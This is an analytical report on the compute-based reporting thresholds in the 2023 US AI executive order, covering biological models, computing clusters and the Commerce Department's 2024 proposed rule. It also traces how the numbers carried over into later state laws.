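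At least three biological models (xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Evo 2) have published compute estimates above 10^23 operations, but the true number is unknown. Epoch AI's 2026 report covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 but doesn't count those above the threshold. It has compute estimates for only a small subset, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. An earlier version of the database had estimates for 147 of its 368 models in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*. Very large runs tend to attract attention, so most models without published estimates are probably small, but drug companies may have trained large ones in private.

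Training compute also grew more slowly than it first appeared. The January 2024 study found that it had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. At ninefold a year, the largest biological model would have grown from xTrimoPGLM-100B's level to 10^26 operations by late 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis of only the largest models found that growth had slowed in about May 2021, to roughly 3.7-fold a year for models of protein and DNA sequences. At that rate, the largest model would not reach 10^26 until about the middle of 2027. Evo 2, the largest model in the table, used 1/44 of that amount, and without the lower threshold the order would have covered no known biological model.

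### What "primarily" covers

If "primarily" has its natural meaning of more than half, a developer could train a model on a large amount of biological data and still be subject only to the threshold of 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI gave the example of Galactica-120B, a 2022 language model trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included the protein database UniProt. Most of its data were text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply to it. The threshold would have applied if 51% of the data had been biological.

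The study also described a hypothetical model. A developer who trains a general model with 10^25 operations typically uses about 10 trillion tokens. The whole public stock of protein sequences, 1.4 trillion tokens, would make up only 14% of that. Since each token takes about the same amount of computation, the developer would spend

0.14 × 10^25 = 1.4 × 10^24 operations

on protein sequences. That is 14 times the biological threshold and more than xTrimoPGLM-100B took in total, yet the model would be exempt. Epoch AI warned that such a model might match or exceed the abilities of smaller, purely biological models that developers did have to report.

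The biological share of a dataset also depends on whether the developer counts tokens or characters. Protein models generally use one token for each amino acid, which biologists write as a single letter, whereas a token of English text averages about four characters. A dataset with equal numbers of protein and text tokens is therefore half biological by tokens but only a fifth biological by characters. The order did not rule out either method, so a developer near the limit could have picked the more convenient one.

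Fine-tuning raises a similar difficulty. One model in Epoch AI's study started as a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which other researchers then trained further on instructions about proteins. The model falls outside the threshold whether or not the original training counts. Most of the data across both stages are ordinary text, and the second stage alone, though its data may be mainly biological, used very little computation.

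The drafters could have covered models trained partly on biological data by counting only the operations spent on that data, and requiring a report above 10^23. But GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so it would have exceeded that threshold if just 0.5% of its training data had been biological sequences. Leading chatbots might then have needed reports, which officials were trying to avoid by setting the general threshold at 10^26. Limiting the 10^23 threshold to models trained "primarily" on biological data excluded chatbots, but it also excluded models with a substantial but smaller share of such data.

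The word "sequence" excluded other models. Some biological models learn mainly from the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and many drug-design models learn from chemical compounds. Small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's 2026 database. Any of these models could have been as large as ESM3 without clearly meeting the condition.

Officials would have struggled to enforce even a clear percentage. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that it may be technically difficult to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

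### Is training compute a good guide to biological risk?

The case against the threshold is that a biological model's danger depends more on what it learned than on how much compute was used to train it. Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that data availability and quality seemed to limit biological models more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for misuse. Its report therefore gave little attention to training compute, which was unusual for the organisation.

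Evo 2's developers excluded certain sequences of viruses and other pathogens from its training data, and EvolutionaryScale did the same for the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. A developer that kept those sequences could use the same number of operations and have the same duty to report, but its model might be much more dangerous. According to Epoch AI's first study, viruses account for about 2% of the protein sequences in one major database, and known pathogens are only some of those viruses. A developer could therefore train on all the sensitive data and stay well below 10^23 operations.

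Small models can still be powerful. The Institute for Law & AI cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which needed very little compute compared with a leading language model. The Institute warns that some fields may need so little compute that a threshold would not restrict development in practice. Developers also build on one another's models. Of the 253 models in Epoch AI's 2026 database that started from an existing model, 58 started from ESM-2, which was probably below the threshold.

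The figure of 10^23 also had no measurements behind it. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a 2026 essay, argues that basic measurements of what biological AI models can do are still missing. If so, the drafters could not have known in 2023 which abilities appear at which scale.

The case for a lower threshold for biological models rests on the kind of harm they could cause. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argued that specialised tools may pose greater biological risks than chatbots and will probably need their own policy. Hopkins explains that a chatbot might help more people produce an existing pathogen, for which there may be vaccines or treatments. Some biological models could also help create something new, raising the limit on how much damage a weapon can do. On this view, a single threshold for all models would have missed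 the ones with the worst possible outcome.

Reporting was also a modest requirement, and the government had few other ways to learn about these models. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models in its 2026 database. Among biological models other than leading chatbots, 1.4% had any documented safeguards. Under the order, developers of the few models above 10^23 operations would at least have had to tell officials what they were doing.

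Even so, the reports might have contained little. Companies initially had to submit only the results of tests they had already run, and most developers of biological models ran none. Developers who publish their model weights would also have had little to report about how they protect them. The threshold may also have picked out the wrong developers. Villalobos and Atanasov found in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that the most capable models, such as ESM3, tended to have more safeguards than the rest, so a threshold based on size would have collected reports mainly from developers who were already careful.

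On balance, the lower threshold was better than none, since it covered an important new model within a year and imposed little burden. But it was a poor filter, because falling below 10^23 operations is much weaker evidence that a biological model is safe than falling below 10^26 is evidence that a general model isn't among the most capable.

### What later proposals use instead

Specialists began to move away from a threshold based only on compute while the order was still in force. *AI and Biosecurity* (2024) proposed that regulation should at first cover biological models trained with very large computing resources, "for example" more than 10^26 operations, on very large amounts of sequence or structure data. It also proposed covering models trained with less computation on especially sensitive data that aren't widely available.

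For ordinary biological data, this would have raised the order's threshold a thousandfold, and none of the models in the table would have reached it. For sensitive data, it could have been much stricter than the order, depending on where regulators set the lower limit. It also included structure data, which the order's wording left out.

In 2025, Hopkins recommended using training compute as only one of several criteria for choosing which biological models to test. She was commenting on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which relies on voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. She recommended that the centre also consider a model's size, training data, generality, ability to work with other models, and ability to act on its own. She thought very few models warranted testing at the time. These criteria can catch a small but dangerous model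 that the 10^23 threshold would miss, but they lack the threshold's main advantage, which is that developers can easily work out in advance whether it applies to them.

Other proposals would control access to the data themselves. Hopkins described "Data Access Levels", under which most biological data would stay open but users would have to prove their identity, or obtain accreditation, to get the most sensitive kinds. GISAID, an international database of influenza sequences, already checks who its users are. A November 2025 executive order on AI and biology requires "uniform and stringent" rules on outside collaborators' access to federal data, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

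These controls target the sensitive 2% more directly than a compute threshold can, but they work only where someone controls access. Public databases already contain billions of sequences that anyone can copy. NTI also found that companies increasingly get their best results from private data. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, attributed large gains in its latest system partly to data it hasn't released. Limits on public or federal data wouldn't affect such a company, but a requirement to report large training runs would.

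## Why 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters

No official is known to have explained the cluster threshold, even as briefly as officials explained the 10^26 threshold, and no public proposal from before the order contains it. The drafters may have chosen it to match the threshold for general models, because a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second could train a model using 10^26 operations in about a month, but only this arithmetic supports that explanation. The threshold was also vague because the drafters didn't specify a number format. It could have meant anything from about 25,000 to about 101,000 of the leading chips of 2023.

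### Place, network and speed

The order covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" but didn't define a data centre, which could be one building or a whole campus. Specialists who count these sites disagree on where one ends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) tre

s the machines on one contiguous campus as a single system. Epoch AI groups buildings up to about 10 km apart if they have the same operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them. A company with four neighbouring buildings, each with a capacity of 3 × 10^19 operations per second, would have had to report a cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 if the campus counted as one data centre, but nothing if each building counted separately.

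A serious AI cluster could easily meet the network condition of links over 100 Gbit/s. The InfiniBand networks that NVIDIA lists for its A100 and H100 clusters run at 200 and 400 Gbit/s. The condition was presumably meant to exclude large collections of ordinary servers that can't work closely together on one model. A link of exactly 100 Gbit/s didn't count, so an owner could have divided a large cluster into two smaller ones, at least on paper, by joining the halves with a single 100 Gbit/s cable. It is unclear whether ten such cables would have counted as ten slow links or one fast one.

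The speed condition has a drafting slip. Section 4.2(b) covers models trained with computing power "greater than" the stated amounts, but for clusters it says "having a theoretical maximum computing capacity of" 10^20 operations per second, without "at least". Read literally, the condition applies only to a cluster with exactly that capacity, though nobody seems to have read it that way.

The condition ends with "for training AI", which could describe either the purpose of the cluster or the kind of arithmetic to count. If it describes the purpose, a company that used its chips only to answer customers' questions could have argued that it had no cluster to report. The words "theoretical maximum" weaken that argument, because they refer to what the machines could do, and chips that answer questions can usually train models too.

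Anyone who possessed such a cluster had to report it. A cloud company clearly possesses its machines, but a start-up that rents them probably doesn't, so the cloud company would have reported the cluster and the start-up only its model.

### Converting the threshold into chips

The Nvidia H100 was the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. Nvidia lists the standard version at 1,979 teraFLOPS (one teraFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second) with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 with 8-bit numbers. Both figures are "with sparsity", and the speeds without it are half as high, according to *H100*, a specification page from Tübingen ML Cloud, a computing service in Germany.

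Sparsity is a shortcut in which a developer sets half of a model's numbers to zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them and finish in about half the time. In its *Methodology* for measuring data centres, Epoch AI warns that Nvidia normally quotes speeds with sparsity, which are double the speeds that apply to most uses.

Dividing 10^20 by each speed gives the number of chips at the threshold.

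| How the speed is counted | Operations per second, per H100 | H100s at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | About 101,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 50,500 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | About 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | About 25,300 |

The highest count is four times the lowest, for the same chip and the same legal text. Morrison Foerster and Tim Fist of CNAS both gave the usual figure of 50,000 chips, which matches the rows for 8-bit numbers without sparsity and 16-bit numbers with sparsity. Data Center Dynamics thought the White House had 16-bit numbers in mind. The data sheet's 16-bit figure assumes sparsity, as an asterisk notes, so anyone who gets 50,000 from that figure without adjusting for sparsity ends up with a threshold half as high as it should be.

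The order's wording gives some support for counting 8-bit operations. It refers to a "theoretical maximum" and to integer operations, and the H100's data sheet lists an integer speed only for 8-bit integers. But the words "for training AI" suggest counting operations in whatever format developers train with. In 2023 that was usually 16 bits, but Epoch AI now believes that most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. On this second reading, the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold fell from 101,000 to about 50,500 as developers moved to 8-bit training, even though the law did not change.

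The case for counting sparsity is weaker. Training runs seldom use it, and the order defines an operation as a mathematical operation or assignment, which excludes multiplications that the chip skips. Still, an official who wanted the highest possible number could have cited the sparsity figure on the data sheet.

The same problem affects comparisons with older clusters. Fist wrote that the threshold was around three times the capacity that OpenAI had probably used to train GPT-4. The leaked figure of 25,000 A100s, at Nvidia's 16-bit speed without sparsity, gives

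25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) = 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second,

which makes the threshold about 13 times as large. It comes to about three times only if the A100s are counted at their highest speed, with 8-bit integers and sparsity, which is four times as fast. Fist may have done this, or he may have used a different estimate of the cluster's size.

### A month to reach 10^26

The 11.6 days that a cluster at the threshold would need to reach 10^26 operations at full speed become 29 days at 40% utilisation, the figure that Pilz and colleagues assume for large training runs. The calculation also works in reverse. To train a 10^26 model in 30 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs

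10^26 ÷ (30 × 86,400 × 0.4) ≈ 9.6 × 10^19 operations per second,

which rounds to 10^20.

The numbers match well, but no known source confirms that the drafters worked this way. Fist made a similar calculation after the signing, as an outsider explaining what the threshold meant. The match is also less striking than it looks, because the drafters seem to have wanted powers of ten. The same training run would take three days at 10^21 operations per second and 289 days at 10^19, so anyone looking for a power of ten to fit 10^26 would most naturally have chosen 10^20, whether they had a month in mind or only a rough idea of how long training takes.

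Some evidence suggests that the drafters did not derive the threshold carefully. A developer training a model for 95 days, about as long as OpenAI reportedly spent on GPT-4, could reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation on a cluster with a capacity of 3 × 10^19, less than a third of the threshold. If the drafters had wanted to find every cluster that could realistically train a reportable model, they would have set the number lower. Longer runs also let smaller clusters reach 10^26 operations, and Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the duration of the largest training runs, measured by computing power, had grown about 1.4-fold each year.

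The link between the two thresholds also requires that the cluster's speed be measured in the number format that the developer actually uses. A cluster of 25,300 H100s reaches 10^20 operations per second when counted at 8 bits with sparsity, but it would run at only a quarter of that speed in ordinary 16-bit training. It would then need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation.

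RAND's earlier limit of 10,000 chips is closer to the smallest cluster that could reach 10^26 operations in a practical time. For H100s without sparsity, it is five to ten times lower than the order's threshold. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 146 days, which is slow but possible for a patient developer. The White House may have wanted fewer reports than RAND's limit would have produced, or it may have set its threshold without comparing the two.

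### Clusters in 2023 and since

No cluster publicly known to have existed in October 2023 clearly reached the threshold. The best documented is the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, which had about 8% of the threshold capacity at 16 bits. Larger ones probably existed by then. Pilz and colleagues found that the capacity of leading AI clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019, reaching 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits with xAI's Colossus in March 2025. At that rate, the largest cluster in October 2023 would have had a 16-bit capacity of around 5.5 × 10^19, a little over half the threshold. At 8 bits, the same cluster would have been just above the threshold.

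The threshold was probably above the 16-bit performance of every cluster then in operation, but this is an extrapolation. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so they could have missed a large private cluster. This is less certain than the equivalent claim that no existing model had used 10^26 operations in training.

Epoch AI has a dated record of the largest sites, which effectively starts in August 2024. It measures each site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's speed with 8-bit numbers and no sparsity. The table compares some of these sites with the threshold. The 16-bit column assumes that every chip runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, as the H100 does.

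| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 at 16 bits | Multiple of 10^20 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | GPT-4's cluster | About 7,900 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
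| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 7.5 | 15 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 15 | 29 |

Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, is the first in the record above the threshold at 8 bits. It was already above the threshold when the record begins in August 2024, so it may have passed it earlier. Colossus 1, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. Its capacity was twice the threshold at 8 bits but about 1% short of it at 16, so whether it exceeded the threshold depended on the number format, which the order did not specify.

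By the day Trump revoked the order, six sites in Epoch AI's record had passed the threshold if operations were counted at 8-bit precision: Papillion, Colossus 1, three more in Google's and Microsoft's networks, and one run by the data centre company STACK. None had passed it at 16-bit precision. The order didn't specify which precision to use, so the owners could have had six clusters to report or none.

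xAI probably had a duty to report on either reading, because the order covered clusters that a company was still developing. Epoch AI's record shows Colossus 1 at 200,000 H100-equivalents on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation. That was also the day xAI released Grok-3, so the date may reflect when the company talked about the expansion and not when it finished it. Work on the extra chips must have been under way while the order was in force. xAI isn't known to have said whether it reported the cluster.

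Since then the largest sites have grown far beyond the threshold. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It lists Colossus 2 as the largest site in late November 2026, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, with 818,000. Even the fifth-largest site had about 15 times the threshold capacity, counting 8-bit operations. A training run using all of Colossus 2 at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in about a day.

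These figures describe whole sites, and the order's definition was narrower. A site may contain several buildings without a fast network between them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) adds that a data centre may be divided between users or run many jobs at once. But the largest sites are so far above the threshold that a tenth of Colossus 2 would still exceed it in either number format.

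Publicly owned machines have grown more slowly. Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan, the largest known public supercomputer, at 22% of Colossus's capacity in March 2025. El Capitan, which is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could therefore perform about 4.4 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second, less than half the threshold. The duty to report clusters also covered universities and other organisations, but in practice it would have applied almost entirely to companies.

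### Why hardware had its own report

The White House text doesn't explain why the government needed to know about clusters as well as models. Researchers writing at the time offered two reasons, both consistent with the order.

One reason to require reports on computing clusters is early warning. A model can't be tested before it exists, but the machines for training it take a long time to install. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site had no AI computing capacity in June 2025 and passed a million H100-equivalents within a year and a half. An owner who had to report a cluster during construction would have given officials months of notice that someone could soon train a much larger model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, published the same month as the order, argued that monitoring large users of computing power would show the government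 which organisations were working at the leading edge, so that it could approach them about risks.

The other reason is that a list of clusters provides a check on developers who don't declare their training runs, because a cluster is easier to detect from outside than the training done in it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, while large-scale AI work needs thousands of physical chips and a great deal of electricity. The Colossus cluster needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 American households.

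Epoch AI's work shows how visible the hardware is. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its staff searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. According to Epoch AI, cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse, and local permits often give the power capacity. Officials could have used the same methods to look for unreported clusters.

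The methods are less reliable near the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, too rough to prove that an owner had 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second rather than 0.9 × 10^20. Each of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. In borderline cases, the government would have needed the owner's figures or an inspection.

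Officials would also have learned little from a cluster report about what the machines were doing. Between 2019 and 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company clusters had about ten times the capacity that the largest training runs needed. An owner with a huge cluster and no model to report might be running experiments or serving customers. The order also didn't require owners to name a cluster's users. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns. If a similar arrangement had existed under the order, the report would have identified only the owner, and officials would have had to find out from the owner who the user was.

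### Splitting a training run between sites

The obvious way around the definition was to use more than one data centre, because the order didn't add their capacities together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "cluster" more broadly, for computing power that works as a single system, even if it is spread over several places. The White House could have chosen a similar definition.

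Banks have long dealt with customers who split payments across accounts or days to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule, a practice called structuring (*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). AI developers could likewise divide a large project into pieces that each stay below a limit.

In 2023 the main reply was that spreading a training run over distant sites to avoid reporting would slow it down. The machines in a run constantly exchange results, which takes longer over long distances. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers usually concentrate their chips in large data centres for this reason.

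That reply may weaken with time. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect companies may increasingly spread training over several locations because no single place can supply enough power. Developers would then split their runs for reasons unrelated to the law.

Such a company would still have clusters to report. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading system in 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second at 16 bits. If its owner divided it equally between ten cities, each part would have 20 times the threshold capacity. Splitting avoids the reporting requirement only when an owner's total capacity is a small multiple of 10^20 operations per second, which was true of the largest developers in 2024 but not in 2026.

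An American company that split its cluster between data centres would have avoided reporting its hardware but still had to report its model, because the 10^26 threshold counted every operation in the training run, wherever the machines were. A foreign customer of an American cloud company could have trained a model of any size without triggering a report by renting machines in two smaller data centres, because section 4.2(c) required a report only if both the model and the cluster were large.

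*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggested two ways to stop cloud customers from avoiding a compute limit. The first was to set the limit in total operations, which a cloud company can calculate from the chip-hours it bills, so that customers could not avoid it by using a smaller cluster or a second site. The second was for cloud companies to look for single customers posing as several, and to share information to find customers who divide their purchases between companies. The paper warned that US antitrust law might restrict this cooperation between competitors. The order included neither measure for the cluster threshold, although the Commerce Department could change the definition and later proposed different rules for networking and for counting operations.

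## How the Commerce Department revised the numbers, and what outlived the order

Biden's order let the Commerce Department replace all three thresholds. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that kept 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, rewrote the definition of a cluster, and left out the biological threshold. BIS isn't known to have finished the rule before Trump revoked the order. The 10^26 threshold remains in state law, but no law in force is known to use either of the other two numbers for its original purpose.

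### The first reports, early 2024

BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to its later account in the Federal Register, the survey went to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On the same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University that companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. She was probably simplifying, since the order covered only models above the thresholds.

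The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), issued three days later, announced that companies now had to share safety test results and report "large computing clusters able to train these systems". No official is known to have come closer to explaining the cluster threshold. The phrase supports the idea that the drafters matched 10^20 operations per second to the threshold for models, but it does not indicate how quickly a cluster had to be able to train one.

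The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish the companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, so there is no public record of which companies replied or whether any had passed a threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security later called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

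In the proposed rule, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide, given that BIS had run a compulsory survey seven months earlier. BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, or it may not have known how to count clusters, since the order didn't specify a number format. BIS cited the public count by Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI for its statement that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

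### What the proposed rule changed

BIS published the rule on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month.

| | The order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
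| Network within a cluster | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No explicit condition |
| Who reports on models | Companies | Any US person or organisation |

BIS's introduction describes the duty to notify as applying to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, but the clause on models covers "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer would therefore have had to notify BIS of a model above that threshold even if it was too narrow to meet the legal definition of a dual-use foundation model. BIS would then have sent the developer questions, mostly about dual-use foundation models.

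In a note to the clause, BIS followed industry convention and counted the most common step in AI arithmetic, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. Under the order, a developer could have tried counting it as one and trained a model using almost 2 × 10^26 operations, by BIS's count, without reporting it.

BIS also defined training to include fine-tuning, a question the order had left open. But the threshold applies to a "training run", and the definition doesn't make clear whether operations from separate stages are added together. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is over the threshold, but neither stage is over it alone.

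For clusters, the words "without sparsity" rule out two of the four ways to convert the threshold into Nvidia H100s, which narrows the range from 25,300–101,000 chips to 50,500–101,000. BIS still didn't specify the number of bits, so the threshold remains uncertain by a factor of two. xAI's Colossus 1 already fell inside the narrower range.

This change is also weak evidence about where 10^20 came from. If the drafters had multiplied 50,000 H100s by the 16-bit speed on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes sparsity, then excluding sparsity raised the threshold to twice the size of the cluster they had in mind. BIS could have halved the number to compensate but left it alone, which suggests either that the number wasn't based on a particular cluster size or that nobody had told BIS it was.

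BIS gave no reason for raising the network speed. The new minimum excludes the links in A100 clusters but not the faster ones in H100 clusters, so BIS may have been updating the condition for newer hardware. Few owners of A100s would have benefited, because even counting 8-bit operations, they would have needed about 160,000 A100s to reach the threshold, more than six times the number OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. The higher minimum did make one form of avoidance easier, because an owner could join two halves of a cluster with 200 Gbit/s links and treat them as separate clusters.

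BIS made another kind of avoidance harder by dropping the order's requirement that the machines share a single data centre. Two neighbouring buildings joined by a fast enough network would more clearly have counted as one cluster. Distant sites might have counted too, but the rule still refers to "data center networking", which an owner could have read to mean a network inside one data centre.

### The missing biological threshold

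The 10^23 figure appears in BIS's introduction but not in the proposed regulation. BIS wrote only that a "separate survey" would cover models trained primarily on biological sequence data. BIS isn't known to have carried out that survey.

One possible reason is that federal agencies have to analyse a rule's effect on small businesses and other small organisations unless they certify that it won't significantly affect many of them. BIS certified this because, it said, passing the thresholds takes "vast computing power" that small entities don't usually have. That is true at 10^26 operations, but it would have been hard to defend at 10^23, which far smaller organisations could afford.

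BIS's broad definition of a company, which "may encompass academic institutions" and research centres, would have made the problem worse. If BIS had kept the lower threshold, a university laboratory with one large protein model would have had to report to BIS every quarter. This explanation is an inference, and BIS may just have wanted to ask biologists different questions.

### Quarterly notices

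Anyone above a threshold, or planning to pass one within six months, would have had to notify BIS each quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. A developer who then fell below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of work for one person.

The fourth-quarter notice would have been due on 15 January. If the rule had been in force by January 2025, xAI would probably have had to declare Grok-3 five days before Trump revoked the order.

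### The reasons BIS gave

BIS spent most of its argument on why the government needed reports at all. Makers of military aircraft, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI. BIS wanted to know how many American companies could build the most advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for defence work, and whether an enemy could disable or misuse them. These reasons don't justify a threshold of 10^26 in particular. With a threshold of 10^25, officials would have learned about more of the models that the defence industry was likely to use.

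BIS discussed the choice of number only in its analysis of small businesses, where it said that 10^26 was above nearly every existing model, so only "well-resourced technology companies" would have to report. Officials had told reporters the same thing in October 2023. BIS had eleven months, a survey and the power to change the threshold, but it published no calculation behind it. It may have had one and kept it private. More likely, officials were still satisfied with 10^26 and saw no reason to reconsider it.

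BIS also expected more companies to reach the threshold as AI advanced, and added that future updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities". Updates can do that only by raising the threshold or otherwise narrowing the rule. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold over time, but BIS seems to have had the opposite in mind.

### Comments on the thresholds

BIS asked for comments on the thresholds, but it issued no final rule, so it had no occasion to publish replies. The agency's side of each argument here therefore has to come from the proposal.

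The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed a threshold based on computing power. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) argued on its behalf that the threshold could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. In the full comment, the Center for Data Innovation (2024) cited Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds and explained that open-source contributors often work informally and across borders, so they may be unable to track who owns a model and how the owner protects it.

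BIS had a good answer on the burden for the time being, because hardly any informal group could pay for 10^26 operations. Meta, which publishes its model weights, could pay for that much compute, but it also had enough lawyers to handle the burden. BIS had no real answer about the models it would miss, apart from its promise to update the technical conditions.

Encode, an advocacy group, thought firm compute thresholds were "likely the best proxy for risk currently available" but wanted BIS to modify or abandon them as soon as better ways of measuring risk emerged. It warned that narrow biological models "well below the proposed thresholds" could be as dangerous as a general model above them. BIS's separate survey would have covered only those biological models above 10^23 operations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*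 also supported computing power as an "interim and evolving threshold", and agreed with BIS that compliance would cost little compared with training a large model.

Other commenters accepted the thresholds but disagreed about what developers should do after passing them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports because it found quarterly ones poorly justified. BIS had chosen quarterly notices to get timely information on a schedule that companies could plan for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, leaned toward more frequent reports. Its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) suggests basing their frequency on the typical length of a large training run, with extra reports for significant surprises. Under BIS's quarterly schedule, a company that decided on 20 April to start a 60-day run could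 finish in June, before the next notice was due on 15 July. With annual reports, the wait for a notice could have been almost a year.

In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that the government track large collections of chips through a registry. A registry could have revealed clusters just below 10^20 operations per second, or clusters that an owner had split up.

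### After the revocation

The proposal was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked the Biden order that had led to the proposal. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under that order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his own policy. BIS isn't known to have issued a final rule since.

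The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the legal power to collect them. BIS had based the rule on the Defense Production Act as well as on Biden's order, so it could have continued if the new administration had wanted it to.

### Where the numbers survived

Other lawmakers had begun to copy the numbers before the revocation.

| Measure | 10^26 for models | 10^23 for biological models | 10^20 for clusters | Outcome |
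|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Yes, if training also cost over $100 million | No | Yes | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| US export rule on model weights | Yes | No | No | Issued January 2025, rescinded that May |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | No | No | Signed, December 2025 |

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It copied the order's definition of a cluster almost word for word, including the network speed of over 100 Gbit/s, but added the "at least" before 10^20 that the White House had left out. Operators of such clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while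 smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A different threshold would not have resolved this objection, because he was criticising the use of size and cost to decide which models to cover.

The export rule, which BIS issued a week before Biden left office, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. It used 10^26 as a starting point but exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the largest openly published one. The effective threshold would have risen automatically as open models grew.

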